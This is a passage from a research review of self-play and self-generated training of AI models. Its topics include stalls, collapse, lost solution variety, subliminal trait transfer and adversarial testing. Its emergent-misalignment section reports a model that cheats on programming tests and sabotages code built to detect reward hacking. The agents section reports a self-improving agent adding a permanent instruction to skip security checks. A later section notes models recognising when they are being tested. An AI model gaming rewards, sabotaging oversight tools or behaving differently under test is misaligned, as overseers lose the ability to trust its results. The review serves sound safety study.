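except that a complexity of 3 or 4 always gives zero. A relevant problem with a simple two-part conclusion might score $4 + 1 + 1 = 6$. The proposer's reward is this score multiplied by the difficulty reward. With the guide, the new problems stayed about as short and simple as the originals.

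The researchers fitted a curve to the share of problems solved at least once and estimated where it would level off. The estimated limit was 7% higher for self-play with the guide than for ordinary reinforcement learning on the original problems alone. Most of that gain remained without the guide. The limit was 65.5% without it and 67.1% with it, a difference not much larger than the 1.1% variation between fits.

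Showing the proposer the unsolved problems seems to have mattered more. Using a proposer that had no guide and did not see these problems brought no improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning. A proposer that saw them but did not learn helped only until the solver had mastered the kinds of problem the proposer wrote.

After about 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model had solved more of the problems than DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter version did in four attempts at each (pass@4). This is impressive for a small model, but the model had made roughly 1,600 attempts at each problem and trained on these same problems throughout, so the comparison does not show that it had become the better prover. The result is good evidence that self-play can keep finding new proofs for a long time, but little evidence of how well the model would do on problems outside the set.

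The guide also depended on outside help. The researchers made it by fine-tuning a copy of the starting model on 2,048 outputs from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, so that it would follow the required format. To write its instructions, they ran a long trial, read the problems the proposer generated and told the guide to mark down the faults they saw. People therefore found the degenerate problems first, and the guide applied their judgement on a large scale.

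### Starting from random weights

Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, also removed the pretrained model, starting instead with two networks with random parameters, a generator and a learner. The generator writes short programs in a minimal programming language, a computer runs them, and the learner practises predicting the next byte of the output. Bytes are numbers from 0 to 255 and can encode text, sound or images. Every possible program runs, so no gate is needed.

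Rewarding the generator for difficulty would fail here, because random bytes are as difficult as possible and contain nothing to learn. The researchers instead reward it for output that continues what the learner has recently been learning:

$$r = \left|\left\langle \nabla L(y;\theta_{\text{now}}),\; P \odot (\theta_{\text{past}}-\theta_{\text{now}})\right\rangle\right|$$

The gradient $\nabla L$ shows how small changes to the learner's parameters would affect its error on the output $y$. The difference $\theta_{\text{past}}-\theta_{\text{now}}$ shows how the parameters have changed since the halfway point of training so far, and $P$ adjusts for the step size of each parameter. The reward is high if learning from $y$ would move the parameters in the direction they have been moving since then. Sequences the learner has mastered receive little reward because their gradient is almost zero, and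 random sequences receive little because their gradient is unrelated to that direction.

By round 512, the generator had written programs that produce Fibonacci, geometric, quadratic and cubic sequences, with values wrapping around after 255. The researchers found none of these among 164 million randomly generated programs.

They then tested the learner on natural data, including web text, images, speech, melodies and human DNA, without training it on any. Its error fell with the amount of computation $C$ roughly as

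$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

On web text, $\alpha$ was 0.123, so ten times the computation removes about 25% of the error above the floor $E$. Published values for models trained directly on text range from 0.048 to 0.099. But $\alpha$ measures only how quickly the error approaches the floor, so a larger value doesn't make self-play the better way to learn about text. The floor is higher without natural data, because no amount of computation can reveal the vocabulary of English or the capital of France. Cowsik and colleagues distinguish such "contingent information" from patterns common to many kinds of data, such as copying and nesting, which a model can discover through self-play.

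In a comparison at about a million parameters, the learner needed 5.34 bits per byte on web text, while a learner trained on random programs needed 7.75. Guessing all byte values with equal probability requires 8 bits per byte. The learner therefore clearly improved on uniform guessing, but it was still far from producing fluent text.

Natural data did influence the design. The researchers used the average error on web text and DNA to choose settings such as learning rate and batch size, and they describe this as limited leakage. They also picked the generator's reward after trying several at small scale, and the comparison they report uses mostly natural data. The error fell predictably on images, speech and music too, which are therefore cleaner tests than text or DNA.

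Self-play also reduced the amount of natural data needed in later training. A model with 24.4 million parameters converged after 320 million tokens of audio, compared with 496 million when it started from random parameters, although the difference in final error was small. These figures exclude the computation used for self-play. All the models had fewer than 25 million parameters, so nobody knows yet whether the method works at the size of a useful language model.

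### Why the gains stop

Self-play on language models typically improves them for a while, then stalls or makes them worse. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, argue that these loops produce more data without producing more to learn. They make this precise by imagining the best summary of the data $X$ by a model $P$ with limited size and computing time. This is the model that minimises

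$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{1}{P(X)}\right]$$

where $|P|$ is the length of the model's own description and the other term is what remains unpredictable. The learnable information is $|P|$ for the best model. A million zeros contain almost none, because a very short description covers them. A million coin tosses also contain almost none, because no description helps to predict them. Useful practice lies in between, and where exactly depends on the learner, since a larger model can find patterns in data that look random to a smaller one.

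On this view, a loop stalls when its problems become too easy or too chaotic for the solver. Liu and colleagues propose continuing to improve the proposer and the verifier along with the solver, giving the model more parameters or computing time as it learns, and bringing in outside material. They argue that a loop without outside material has only a limited amount to learn from.

Some of the evidence fits this well. In Pu and colleagues' runs with a strict gate, accuracy rose quickly for about 160 steps while the proposer was contributing new problems. It rose more slowly until about step 440, while the solver reused old problems, and hardly rose after that. By the end, fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs qualified for the training set.

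Self-training can also fail when the model still has more to learn, because it lacks information about which answers are right. On DAPO, training with correct answers kept improving the model after the self-consistency run had peaked, so the model could still have learned more from the same questions.

A loop can also stall because the solver's attempts at a problem become nearly identical. This happened when Bailey and colleagues tried a different training rule. Almost every problem then had a success rate of either 0 or 1, and the proposer receives no reward for such problems, so it stopped learning.

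Wang and colleagues turned the idea of learnable information into something a developer can measure. After each round, they train a small language model on that round's questions and answers, and then test how well it predicts the next round's. If $\ell_{t-1}(D)$ is the small model's average error per token on dataset $D$ after training on round $t-1$, the learnable information gain is

$$C_t = \ell_{t-1}(D_t) - \ell_{t-1}(D_{t-1})$$

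In a 15-round run of R-Zero on a 4-billion-parameter model, the gain reached zero in round 3, meaning that the new round looked much like the previous one. Accuracy peaked at 43.0% in round 4 and fell to 28.9% by round 15. The share of problems with at least one right answer in eight attempts fell from 75.4% to 55.6%, and the average number of different correct solutions per problem from 2.6 to 1.4.

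The measure predicts the peak in accuracy better than it explains the decline. A lack of new material should make accuracy level off, but accuracy fell by a third. This is probably because training keeps rewarding the answers the model already gives most often after it has nothing new to learn, which narrows its range of solutions.

A high gain does not prove learning either, because the formula counts any change in the text as a gain. Random bytes would keep the gain high if each round were more random than the last, and a proposer that had just started writing convoluted "A or B or C" problems would probably seem to supply something new.

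### Failures that show during training

During the collapse that Shafayat and colleagues observed, the training reward suddenly jumped, and so did the measured difference between the model and its starting version. A developer who knew these signs could easily spot them without having correct answers, but one who looked only at the reward would have mistaken the collapse for a breakthrough. Correct answers for 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems, were enough to find a good stopping point, because accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set.

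R-Zero's decline was harder to spot. Wang and colleagues tracked four common warning signs: the variance of the rewards, the randomness of the model's choices, and two measures of variety in its text. All four fluctuated without indicating a problem while accuracy fell. In all six methods tested, the learnable information gain dropped below their alarm level one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. When training stopped soon after the alarm, average accuracy across the six was 46.3% instead of 39.0%, within a point of the accuracy at the best possible stopping time. This is encouraging, though six similar methods are a small sample.

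The gap between self-consistency and true accuracy was an early sign that the filter was letting errors through, but measuring that gap requires running the programs, which a training loop without a checker cannot do. Reading the Lean problems was enough to reveal the degenerate ones, but the count of solvable problems made training look better than it was.

None of these signals can reveal a blind spot that lies outside both the proposer's problems and the test problems.

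## Losses and faults that the training score does not show

Most training runs track one number, the average share of answers that pass the check. That average can rise while the model loses the ability to solve some problems or picks up habits that the check doesn't cover. Training on human data can also cause both kinds of damage, so it matters whether self-generated training causes more.

### One attempt or many

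Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, it solves the problem at least once in $k$ attempts with probability $1-(1-p)^k$.

Suppose a base model, meaning the model before reinforcement learning, solves each problem on 2% of attempts. Its pass@1 is 2% and its pass@256 is about 99%. After training, it solves 60% of the problems on 90% of attempts and never solves the rest. Its pass@1 rises to 54%, but its pass@256 falls to 60%. The trained model is much better for someone who asks once, but someone who can make more than about 45 attempts at each problem, and has a checker to pick out the right answer, should prefer the base model.

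Pass@256 also matters for further training, which is unlikely to bring back the 40% of problems that the trained model never solves.

### Does reinforcement learning teach anything new?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found a milder version of this pattern in real models. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition mathematics problems with GRPO, the method DeepSeek-AI used, which compares each answer with the model's other answers to the same problem. They tested the trained model on 821 other problems from the same collection.

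| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain came in the first 150 training steps, and most of the loss came afterwards. In mathematics, programming and image-based problems, the base models overtook the trained ones once both had enough attempts. A base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

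Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes a model more likely to give right answers that it could already produce, without adding new ways of reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000, so a base model given many attempts could guess some of them. To check for this, the researchers read the base model's reasoning on the hardest AIME problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for five of the six they could judge. They found the same pattern in programming, where guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible.

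Later work has weakened the stronger part of the conclusion. *ProRL* (2025), from Nvidia, trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wider range of tasks. It reported that the trained model solved some tasks that the base model had failed in every attempt.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, explain how a model can gain new solutions while its pass@256 falls. Raising the success rate $p$ on one problem raises that problem's pass@k at the rate

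$$k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

For $k = 256$ and $p = 1/8$, this is about $4 \times 10^{-13}$, so once the model solves a problem in one attempt out of eight, further practice on it can hardly improve pass@256. The practice still concentrates probability on the solutions the model already produces most often, which apparently makes the model worse at problems it rarely solves.

In their own run, on a mathematics version of the same Qwen model, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth and twentieth epochs, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had missed in all 256 attempts, mostly early in training, but it missed a larger number that the base model had solved. Luck may explain some of these changes, since a model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 77% chance of missing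 it 256 times in a row.

Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Chen and colleagues trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. This raised pass@256 above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. GRPO gets no training signal from such problems, but here each wrong answer received a reward of −1. The reward did not indicate the right answer, but it made the wrong answers the model had tried less likely, which left more probability for all the others. Training can therefore sometimes help with problems the model has failed on every attempt, although the model must still find the right answer by chance.

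They turned this into a method that gives most weight to unsolved problems. On the 2025 AIME, it raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3%, or from 16 problems to 19. On OlympiadBench, it kept pass@256 at the base model's 78.5%, while a standard method lowered it to 68.7%. However, its pass@1 was 37.1%, compared with 39.6% for GRPO. Stopping training after five passes also avoided much of the loss in pass@256.

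Two other papers argue that training can add abilities. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for using a curriculum, which introduces problems in a planned order. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features, or patterns of activity in the network, that have no measurable link to reasoning early in reinforcement learning but a clear one by the end. This evidence is indirect because a feature can develop without the model solving anything it couldn't solve before.

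It now seems that reinforcement learning can sometimes add solutions. There is still good evidence, at least for models of around 7 billion parameters, that the problems a model can no longer solve after standard training often outnumber the ones it has learned to solve. The 2026 results in research mathematics don't settle whether this is also true of larger models, because that would require comparing the same models before and after reinforcement learning.

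### Solutions the model no longer tries

A model can also keep solving a problem but lose most of its ways of solving it. Zhou and Li (2026) studied this in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* using Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9. A program can list every solution, so they could measure coverage, the share of all solutions that a model finds in 320 attempts.

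Between steps 50 and 275 of one run, pass@1 rose from 5.1% to 28.5% while coverage fell from 33.7% to 11.1%. The researchers then supplied the opening of a solution, such as "4 ×", for the model to finish. The trained model completed a solution of the chosen kind 21.2% of the time with an opening, compared with 1.8% without one. When given 28 openings that it had used at step 50 but never used in 320 attempts at step 275, it still completed the solution 53% of the time.

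The model had therefore kept most of the skill but no longer started those solutions. AlphaZero's search has a similar problem with moves that its network rates as poor. The remedy can take fairly little compute, since the model can still produce the solutions. Zhou and Li blended some of the final model's layers with the same layers from step 50, which raised coverage from 11.1% to 15.2% with no loss of accuracy.

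Starting from the same 3-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning reached a pass@1 of 42.9% with 26.8% coverage, while training on solutions from the listing program reached 33.3% with 70.9% coverage. Coverage was higher with the supplied solutions partly because there were several per problem. With only one per problem, coverage was 47.1%.

Other comparisons support this. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts they tested. *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning reduces the variety of wrong reasoning paths, while training on supplied solutions adds correct ones. But in the Countdown and DeepSeek-R1 comparisons, the supplied solutions came from a program or a stronger model, and DeepSeek-R1 had itself learned by reinforcement learning. These two comparisons show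 that outside solutions can preserve or add breadth, but they do not show that human solutions are better.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always narrow a model. OLMo-3, an openly documented 7-billion-parameter model, was trained first on supplied answers, then on preferences between answers, and then by reinforcement learning. Over these stages, its average pass@1 on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 44.7% to 61.3%, and its pass@64 rose from 78.1% to 82.8%. The variety of its opening calculations hardly changed. In a Qwen model that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, this variety fell by about 30% on Zhou and Li's entropy measure, although pass@64 stayed level.

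### Self-improvement reversal

Narrowing also occurs with simpler kinds of self-training. In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2025) trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on general knowledge, mathematics and programming. In the first round, each model learned from the solutions in the datasets. In each of the next four rounds, it answered every question 50 times and then trained on its own correct answers, trained on pairs of correct and incorrect answers, or alternated between the two.

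Accuracy usually rose. For example, alternating the two methods took the model Mistral-7B from about 62% to 73% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The researchers then gave the first-round model up to 64 tries at each test problem that Mistral-7B had got wrong after the first round but right later. It solved nearly all of them, so self-training had mostly made the model better at choosing among answers it could already give.

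As accuracy rose, the answers became less varied in wording, meaning and the equations they used. Wu and colleagues call this combination "self-improvement reversal".

They also took models trained on GSM8K and tested them on harder algebra problems with five levels of difficulty. Training on correct answers, alone or in alternation, reduced overall accuracy on these. Training only on pairs raised it but increased the relative gap between the easiest and hardest levels,

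$$\frac{\text{accuracy}_1 - \text{accuracy}_5}{\text{accuracy}_1}$$

The researchers interpret this as fitting easy problems at the expense of difficult ones, but the formula doesn't establish that, because the gap can widen without any loss of accuracy. For example, if accuracy rises from 60% to 70% on the easiest level and stays at 20% on the hardest, the gap widens from 67% to 71%.

*Reversal Is Structural* links mathematics problems to the concepts they require, and argues that the losses follow this structure and are not a statistical quirk. It proposes recovering rare and advanced skills with training that takes these concepts into account.

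The first round is a useful comparison because the models trained on GSM8K solutions written by people. Variety declined from there as the models trained on their own answers. But no model trained on human solutions in the later rounds, so repeated training on any small collection might have caused some of the decline.

### When accuracy itself collapses

Training can also destroy the ability it is meant to improve. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on competitive programming and rewarded programs that passed the tests. Lin used REINFORCE, a simpler method than GRPO, and did not rescale the rewards within each group of answers. Accuracy rose from 25% to 81% in about 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200.

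That was a single run, but Lin reproduced the pattern in a milder form. These experiments chained ten rounds of 20 steps, with each round starting from the model produced by the previous one. In the 7-billion-parameter runs, accuracy in the average round peaked at 34% and ended at 17%. Typically, more than three quarters of the drop came in one step. In one short run on a different model, Gemma-3-4B, accuracy also rose to 33% and then fell back to zero.

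Final accuracy depended heavily on the starting point. The model saved at step 50 of the long run had 81% accuracy after 20 more training steps, while the model saved at step 150 had zero after the same training.

A common safeguard is to penalise the model for moving away from an earlier version of itself, but this did not prevent the collapse here. In three chained rounds of 50 steps, accuracy ended at 6%, 75% and 22% without the penalty, and at 7%, 10% and 8% with a constant penalty. Lin suggests that the penalty tied the model to versions that had already deteriorated. Other remedies did better in the ten-round experiments.

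| Remedy | 3-billion-parameter model, final accuracy | 7-billion-parameter model, final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 11.8% |
| A record of earlier rounds, used to decide how to continue | 9.5% | 13.8% |
| Stopping soon after the expected peak and keeping the best version | 8.2% | 22.2% |
| GRPO instead of REINFORCE | 6.8% | 20.7% |
| GRPO with early stopping | Not reported | 17.0% |

Early stopping and GRPO helped the larger model most, but its average never got back to the 25% it had scored before training. GRPO left the drop within each round almost unchanged, at about 17 points, and helped mainly because more of the progress carried over from one round to the next. Most results average only three to five runs, and one collapse in the last round explains why combining GRPO with early stopping looks worse than either alone.

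Reinforcement learning with tests probably does not always cause this collapse. Yue and colleagues trained a model of the same size for 450 steps, and its pass@1 was still rising. Anyone plotting the accuracy at every step would have seen the collapse, but a developer who compared only the first and last step of each round could easily have missed the better versions in between.

The published comparison gives little support for Lin's conclusion that the gains also fail to carry over to harder or non-English problems. It tests C++ problems and non-English prompts, but no harder set. After five rounds without a remedy, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 16% in C++, but there is no score for the same model before training. Every model scored about zero on the non-English prompts, including a much larger one that had no such training, so these scores can't show what training changed.

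The size of the damage depends on the test. After five rounds of training without a remedy, models scored 12.3% on the usual Python problems and 41.5% on another set. None of the experiments used human-written programs for training, so they don't show whether such data would have been safer.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Self-generated data can also carry traits unrelated to the task. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a language model (the teacher) that it loved cats and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They filtered out everything except the numbers, then trained another copy of the model (the student) on the lists. The student became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal. The effect appeared mainly when teacher and student shared a base model.

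A toy model shows why a shared starting point matters. Suppose a student model has two parameters, $a$ and $b$. The numbers it writes depend on $a + 2b$, and its preference for cats depends on $b$ alone. The teacher is a copy of the student with $b$ raised by 0.1, so its $a + 2b$ is 0.2 higher. Training the student to match the teacher's numbers raises $b$ twice as fast as $a$, until $a$ has risen by 0.04 and $b$ by 0.08. The student has picked up most of the teacher's added preference for cats from data that never mentioned them.

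More generally, let $\Delta$ be the small difference between the teacher's parameters and the student's, and let the matrix $J$ describe how the outputs respond to each parameter. The teacher's outputs differ by about $J\Delta$, and one small training step to match them moves the student by $\eta J^\top J \Delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The part of this movement in the teacher's direction is proportional to

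$$\Delta^\top J^\top J \Delta = \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the data are about. If the two have different base models, their parameters don't correspond and the argument fails. It also covers only one small step and doesn't say how strong the effect will be.

Self-generated training automatically meets the condition, because the learner or a recent version of it writes the data. If training continues from the latest version, any trait that version has is already in the parameters and doesn't have to pass through the data. Hidden transfer through the data matters when developers go back to the original model and train it on a later version's filtered output. The data could then carry over a fault that they might have expected the fresh start to remove.

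Researchers dispute how much this matters in practice. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment on openly available models, mainly a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. LoRA freezes a model's parameters and trains a small add-on, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. In the wolf experiment, the model named a wolf 8.9% of the time before training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves. After training, it did so 50.4% of the time at rank 32, but only 1.0% at rank 2 and 10.3% at rank 512. When the researchers trained all the parameters instead, the effect disappeared.

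The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. At rank 32, removing the prompt used in training reduced the figure from 50.4% to 12.9%. A student trained with a prompt that called it ChatGPT named wolves up to 98% of the time with that prompt, but about 1% of the time when the prompt called it Qwen.

These results suggest that runs that update all the parameters are at less risk than the original study implied. But they don't fully explain the original findings, because the effect was most reliable in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Whether the trait appears also depends strongly on the prompt, so a developer who tests only one prompt could easily miss it.

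Human writing lacks this hidden channel, which requires data from a network with nearly the same parameters as the model being trained. Human writing can still teach a model attitudes through its content, but a careful filter can often find them.

### When cheating spreads

Reward hacking can do more harm than inflating a score. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a pretrained model on documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on programming tasks from the company's own training runs, choosing tasks where such cheating would work.

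At about the same time as the model learned to cheat on programming tests, it began to misbehave in evaluations unrelated to passing them. For example, when asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. Standard safety training made the model behave well in ordinary conversation, but some misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent. The training reward would not have revealed any of this, because cheating earned full marks.

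One remedy was to say in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable for this task. The model still cheated, but the misbehaviour mostly did not spread, so the harm seems to come less from the cheating itself than from learning to do something the model has reason to think is forbidden. The experiment was designed to make cheating likely, so it shows that reward hacking can lead to wider misbehaviour, but not how often it does.

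Training on supplied examples can have a similar result. Nief and colleagues note that earlier work by Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a narrow task can make a model misbehave broadly. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, October 2026) showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. In reinforcement learning, nobody has to supply the bad examples, because the model can find them and the reward then reinforces them.

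### Agents that keep what they learn

Some agents improve without changing the model's parameters. They store past experience and rewrite their own instructions and tools, and later versions inherit the results. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys what can go wrong. Several studies it cites found losses that the system's own measure of progress missed. In one, the scores that a system used to accept its updates rose while its correctness on an outside test fell. In another, an agent had more trouble finding the right skill as it stored more of them.

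Roesner and Kohno's (2026) clearest example of a safety failure concerns Hyperagents, a system in which one agent rewrites both a second agent that does the tasks and its own procedure for making improvements. They gave the system programming tasks involving websites with self-signed security certificates, which normal checks reject. The system added a permanent instruction to skip the checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks. Further improvement on a clean set of tasks did not remove the instruction.

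The instruction probably survived the clean tasks because skipping a security check rarely makes a program fail a test, so keeping the instruction would not lower a score based on working programs. A human engineer who tuned the agent on the same flawed tasks might well have added the same shortcut, so the original mistake is not unique to self-improvement. But a person reviewing the instructions could recognise the line as dangerous, whereas an automatic loop keeps it unless something measures security.

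According to research that Pu and colleagues cite, accumulated experience can also weaken an agent's safety behaviour, even when none of that experience is malicious. Here too, self-generated data is only part of the explanation, because ordinary fine-tuning on harmless examples can have the same effect. To isolate the effect of self-generated data, researchers would have to give one agent its own experience and another the same amount of human-written material, then measure each agent's capability and safety after every update. The survey found that studies of reusable improvement procedures have mostly concentrated on capability.

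## How to test a self-trained system

People found most of the weaknesses described so far by deliberately looking for them. Counting failures on randomly drawn cases measures average performance well but has limits as a safety test.

### A perfect score on random cases

If a system fails on a share $p$ of cases, it passes $n$ independent random cases with probability $(1-p)^n$. For $p = 3/n$, this is

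$$\left(1-\frac{3}{n}\right)^n \approx e^{-3} \approx 0.05$$

If a system's failure rate is $3/n$ or higher, it has at most about a 5% chance of getting through $n$ trials without a failure. A tester who sees no failures in $n$ trials can therefore put the failure rate below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. With 3,000 trials, the bound is 0.1%, the failure rate of the insurer's program in the earlier example. Ruling out a rate of one in a million with the same confidence takes about three million trials without a failure.

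The trials have to be independent. Suppose a test contains 300 questions in ten wordings each, and the system gets all ten wordings of a question right or all ten wrong. The 3,000 trials then count as only 300 independent trials, and the bound is 1%. Tests written by a model are especially likely to lack independence if the model's questions resemble one another.

The bound also holds only for cases drawn in the same way as the test cases. It does not apply to the insurer's claims from a fraudster, who chooses which claims to file. For the same reason, years of ordinary games against KataGo were weak evidence of how it would play against an opponent who sets out to build rings.

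A tester who suspects a weakness can deliberately sample the relevant cases. The first two-accident claim would reveal the flaw in the insurer's program. Testing each rare category separately gives each its own $3/n$ bound, but someone has to think of the category first.

Some language models can recognise when they are being tested, which adds another difficulty. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its results may not apply to real use, even if the questions are the same. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this "evaluation awareness" may be more common than the company believes.

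### Training an attacker

The alternative is adversarial search. A tester freezes the system, trains an attacker against it, and reports the attacker's success rate and the compute it used as a share of the system's training compute. The original ring attack on KataGo, for example, won 97% of games at 4,096 visits, using 14% of KataGo's training compute.

Including the compute needed for an attack lets testers compare systems that all have weaknesses. A defence that raises this from 1% of the system's training compute to 20% is an improvement, even if the attack still works.

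As in Go, reporting an attack's compute only as a share of the system's training compute can mislead, because doubling the system's general training halves the share even if the attack stays the same. Testers should therefore report the absolute amount of compute too. They should also distinguish the effort needed to find an attack from the effort needed to repeat it, since an amateur could repeat the ring attack by hand.

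An attacker also needs a reliable way to tell when it has succeeded. In Go, the rules determine who won. But if a learned judge decides whether a language model's answer is bad, the attacker may learn to elicit good answers that the judge wrongly marks as failures. The test would then measure the judge's weaknesses instead of the model's.

A successful attack proves that a blind spot exists, but after a failed attack, a different attacker, another method or a larger budget might still find one. For example, a tester who had tried only fresh attackers on the Go program from the nine-round experiment might have declared it safe when it searched deeply, even though the ninth adversary could still beat it.

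Testing only with variants of known attacks is risky too. The defender has practised against the known attacks, and variants tend to target the same kind of weakness. Someone who only refined ring attacks would probably have missed the gift attack. Attackers should therefore start from several different points, including some that played no part in the system's training.

### Chess models that seem to know the rules

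In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) show how much the choice of attacker matters. They trained 24 small language models on records of chess games, then tested whether the models had learned the rules. The records came from human games, chess engines, and random legal moves. The models did not learn by self-play, so they also offer a rough check on whether blind spots arise without it.

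Balogh and Jelasity call a model sound if its next move is legal after every legal sequence of moves that leaves the game unfinished. The models trained on the largest collections came close by the usual measure, the share of their moves in test games that were legal, which ranged from 99.75% to 99.98%.

The attackers play White and make only legal moves. An attack succeeds if the model, playing Black, makes an illegal move or wrongly predicts that the game has ended. The strongest attacker looks one move ahead and chooses

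$$a^* = \arg\max_{a\ \text{legal}}\;\max_{b\ \text{illegal after}\ a} M(b \mid s, a)$$

where $s$ is the game so far and $M$ is the probability the model gives to a reply. In other words, it picks the legal move after which the model gives some illegal reply the highest probability. This attacker needs no training, but it does need access to the model's probabilities.

Another attacker plays the legal move to which the model assigns the lowest probability, which is meant to lead to unfamiliar positions. A third uses a probe, a small extra network that predicts where the pieces are from the model's internal activity, and picks the move that makes this prediction least accurate. For comparison, White also plays games using random legal moves, or the legal move to which the model assigns the highest probability.

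Each attacker played 1,000 games from different openings, because a model that always picks its most likely move would otherwise repeat the same game. The table shows the attackers' success rates against a model trained on 16 million human games. Move counts for the random openings include both players' moves.

| How White chooses moves | Openings from the training games | 20 random opening moves | 60 random opening moves |
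|---|---|---|---|
| Makes an illegal reply most likely | About 38% | 66.7% | 86.4% |
| At random | 10.7% | 24.4% | 49.5% |
| Model's likeliest legal move | 28.7% | 20.3% | 35.1% |
| Model's least likely legal move | About 7% | 16.5% | 37.4% |
| Makes the probe least accurate | About 6% | 8.0% | 24.5% |

With familiar openings, two attack methods that sounded reasonable caused failures in only 6% or 7% of games, which was worse than random moves did. A better attack caused failures in 38%, so a tester who tried only the first two would have underestimated how often the system could be made to fail.

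The unfamiliar openings raised the strongest attacker's success rate to 86%. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that a model trained on good play concentrates on a few sensible moves, which keep the game in familiar positions and make the model look more robust than it is. The random openings were also longer than the familiar ones, so unfamiliarity may not explain the whole increase.

This pattern resembles the weakness of self-trained programs, but this model learned from human games, which is good evidence that self-generated training is not the only source of such blind spots. More varied data did not solve the problem. Against a model trained on ten million random games, the strongest attacker succeeded in 97% of games. The model made an illegal move in 45% of the games, and in the attacker's other successes it wrongly predicted the end of the game.

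The same experiment shows why a test should measure the attacker's effort as well as its success rate. The researchers trained another model on those random games to predict all the legal moves in each position, instead of only the move played. The attacker succeeded slightly more often against this model, in 99% of games, but the model was harder to attack because games lasted 81 moves on average after the opening, compared with 52 for the first model.

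Many models also became extremely unreliable after 150 moves, the maximum length of their training games. Tests should therefore include some cases longer than any in training. The way a model picks its moves matters too. When the model that was trained on human games sampled each move from its four most likely options, the strongest attacker's success rate from familiar openings rose from about 38% to 65%.

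A tester who finds accurate information inside a model still has to attack the model to check whether that information affects its behaviour. In one version of the human-games model, trained together with its probe, the probe recovered the board position almost perfectly. Yet only 2.3% of the illegal moves that the probe-based attacker provoked would have been legal on the board the probe recovered. The network contained information about the correct position but apparently made little use of it in choosing moves.

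### Benchmarks wear out

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases, so its scores gradually become less reliable as a system uses them to improve itself. Suppose 100 versions of a system each answer correctly 50% of the time, and a developer tests them all on the same 1,000 questions. Chance typically moves each score by about 1.6 percentage points. If the versions' errors are independent, the best score will be about 54% on average. A training loop that keeps the top-scoring version will then record a gain of about four points, even though that version is no better than the others.

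Repeated use also weakens the $3/n$ bound. If a developer tests $k$ versions chosen in advance and one has no failures, the 95% bound for that version is about $\ln(20k)/n$. An improvement loop is worse, because each new version depends on earlier test results. If each of $k$ tests returns only "accept" or "reject", there are $2^k$ possible histories, each of which could lead to a different final system. Allowing for all of them gives

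$$p < \frac{3 + k\ln 2}{n}$$

The next table applies this reasoning to a final version that passes all 3,000 cases.

| How the developer used the test | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| Once, on the final version | 0.1% |
| On 100 versions chosen in advance | 0.25% |
| In 100 rounds of feedback, accepting at most five changes | 0.7% |
| In 100 rounds of feedback, with no limit on acceptances | 2.4% |

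These are worst-case guarantees, and the true failure rate may be much lower. The tester can strengthen them by revealing less, for example by withholding exact scores and accepting a change only if it beats the current version by a clear margin. Better still, the tester can keep a fresh set of cases for the final version, which restores the 0.1% bound. New cases are easy to generate for games and programs, but if the system's own proposer writes them, they may miss the same situations that its training missed.

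Some systems also revise their own improvement procedure. In their survey of trustworthy self-improvement, Pu and colleagues warn that when this procedure includes the evaluation criteria, a higher score may reflect a change in what the system measures. They propose paired continuations with matched budgets. For example, a developer would run two copies of the same version, one with the old procedure and one with the new, and judge both by the same outside test. This separates the effect of the new procedure from the effect of running for longer.

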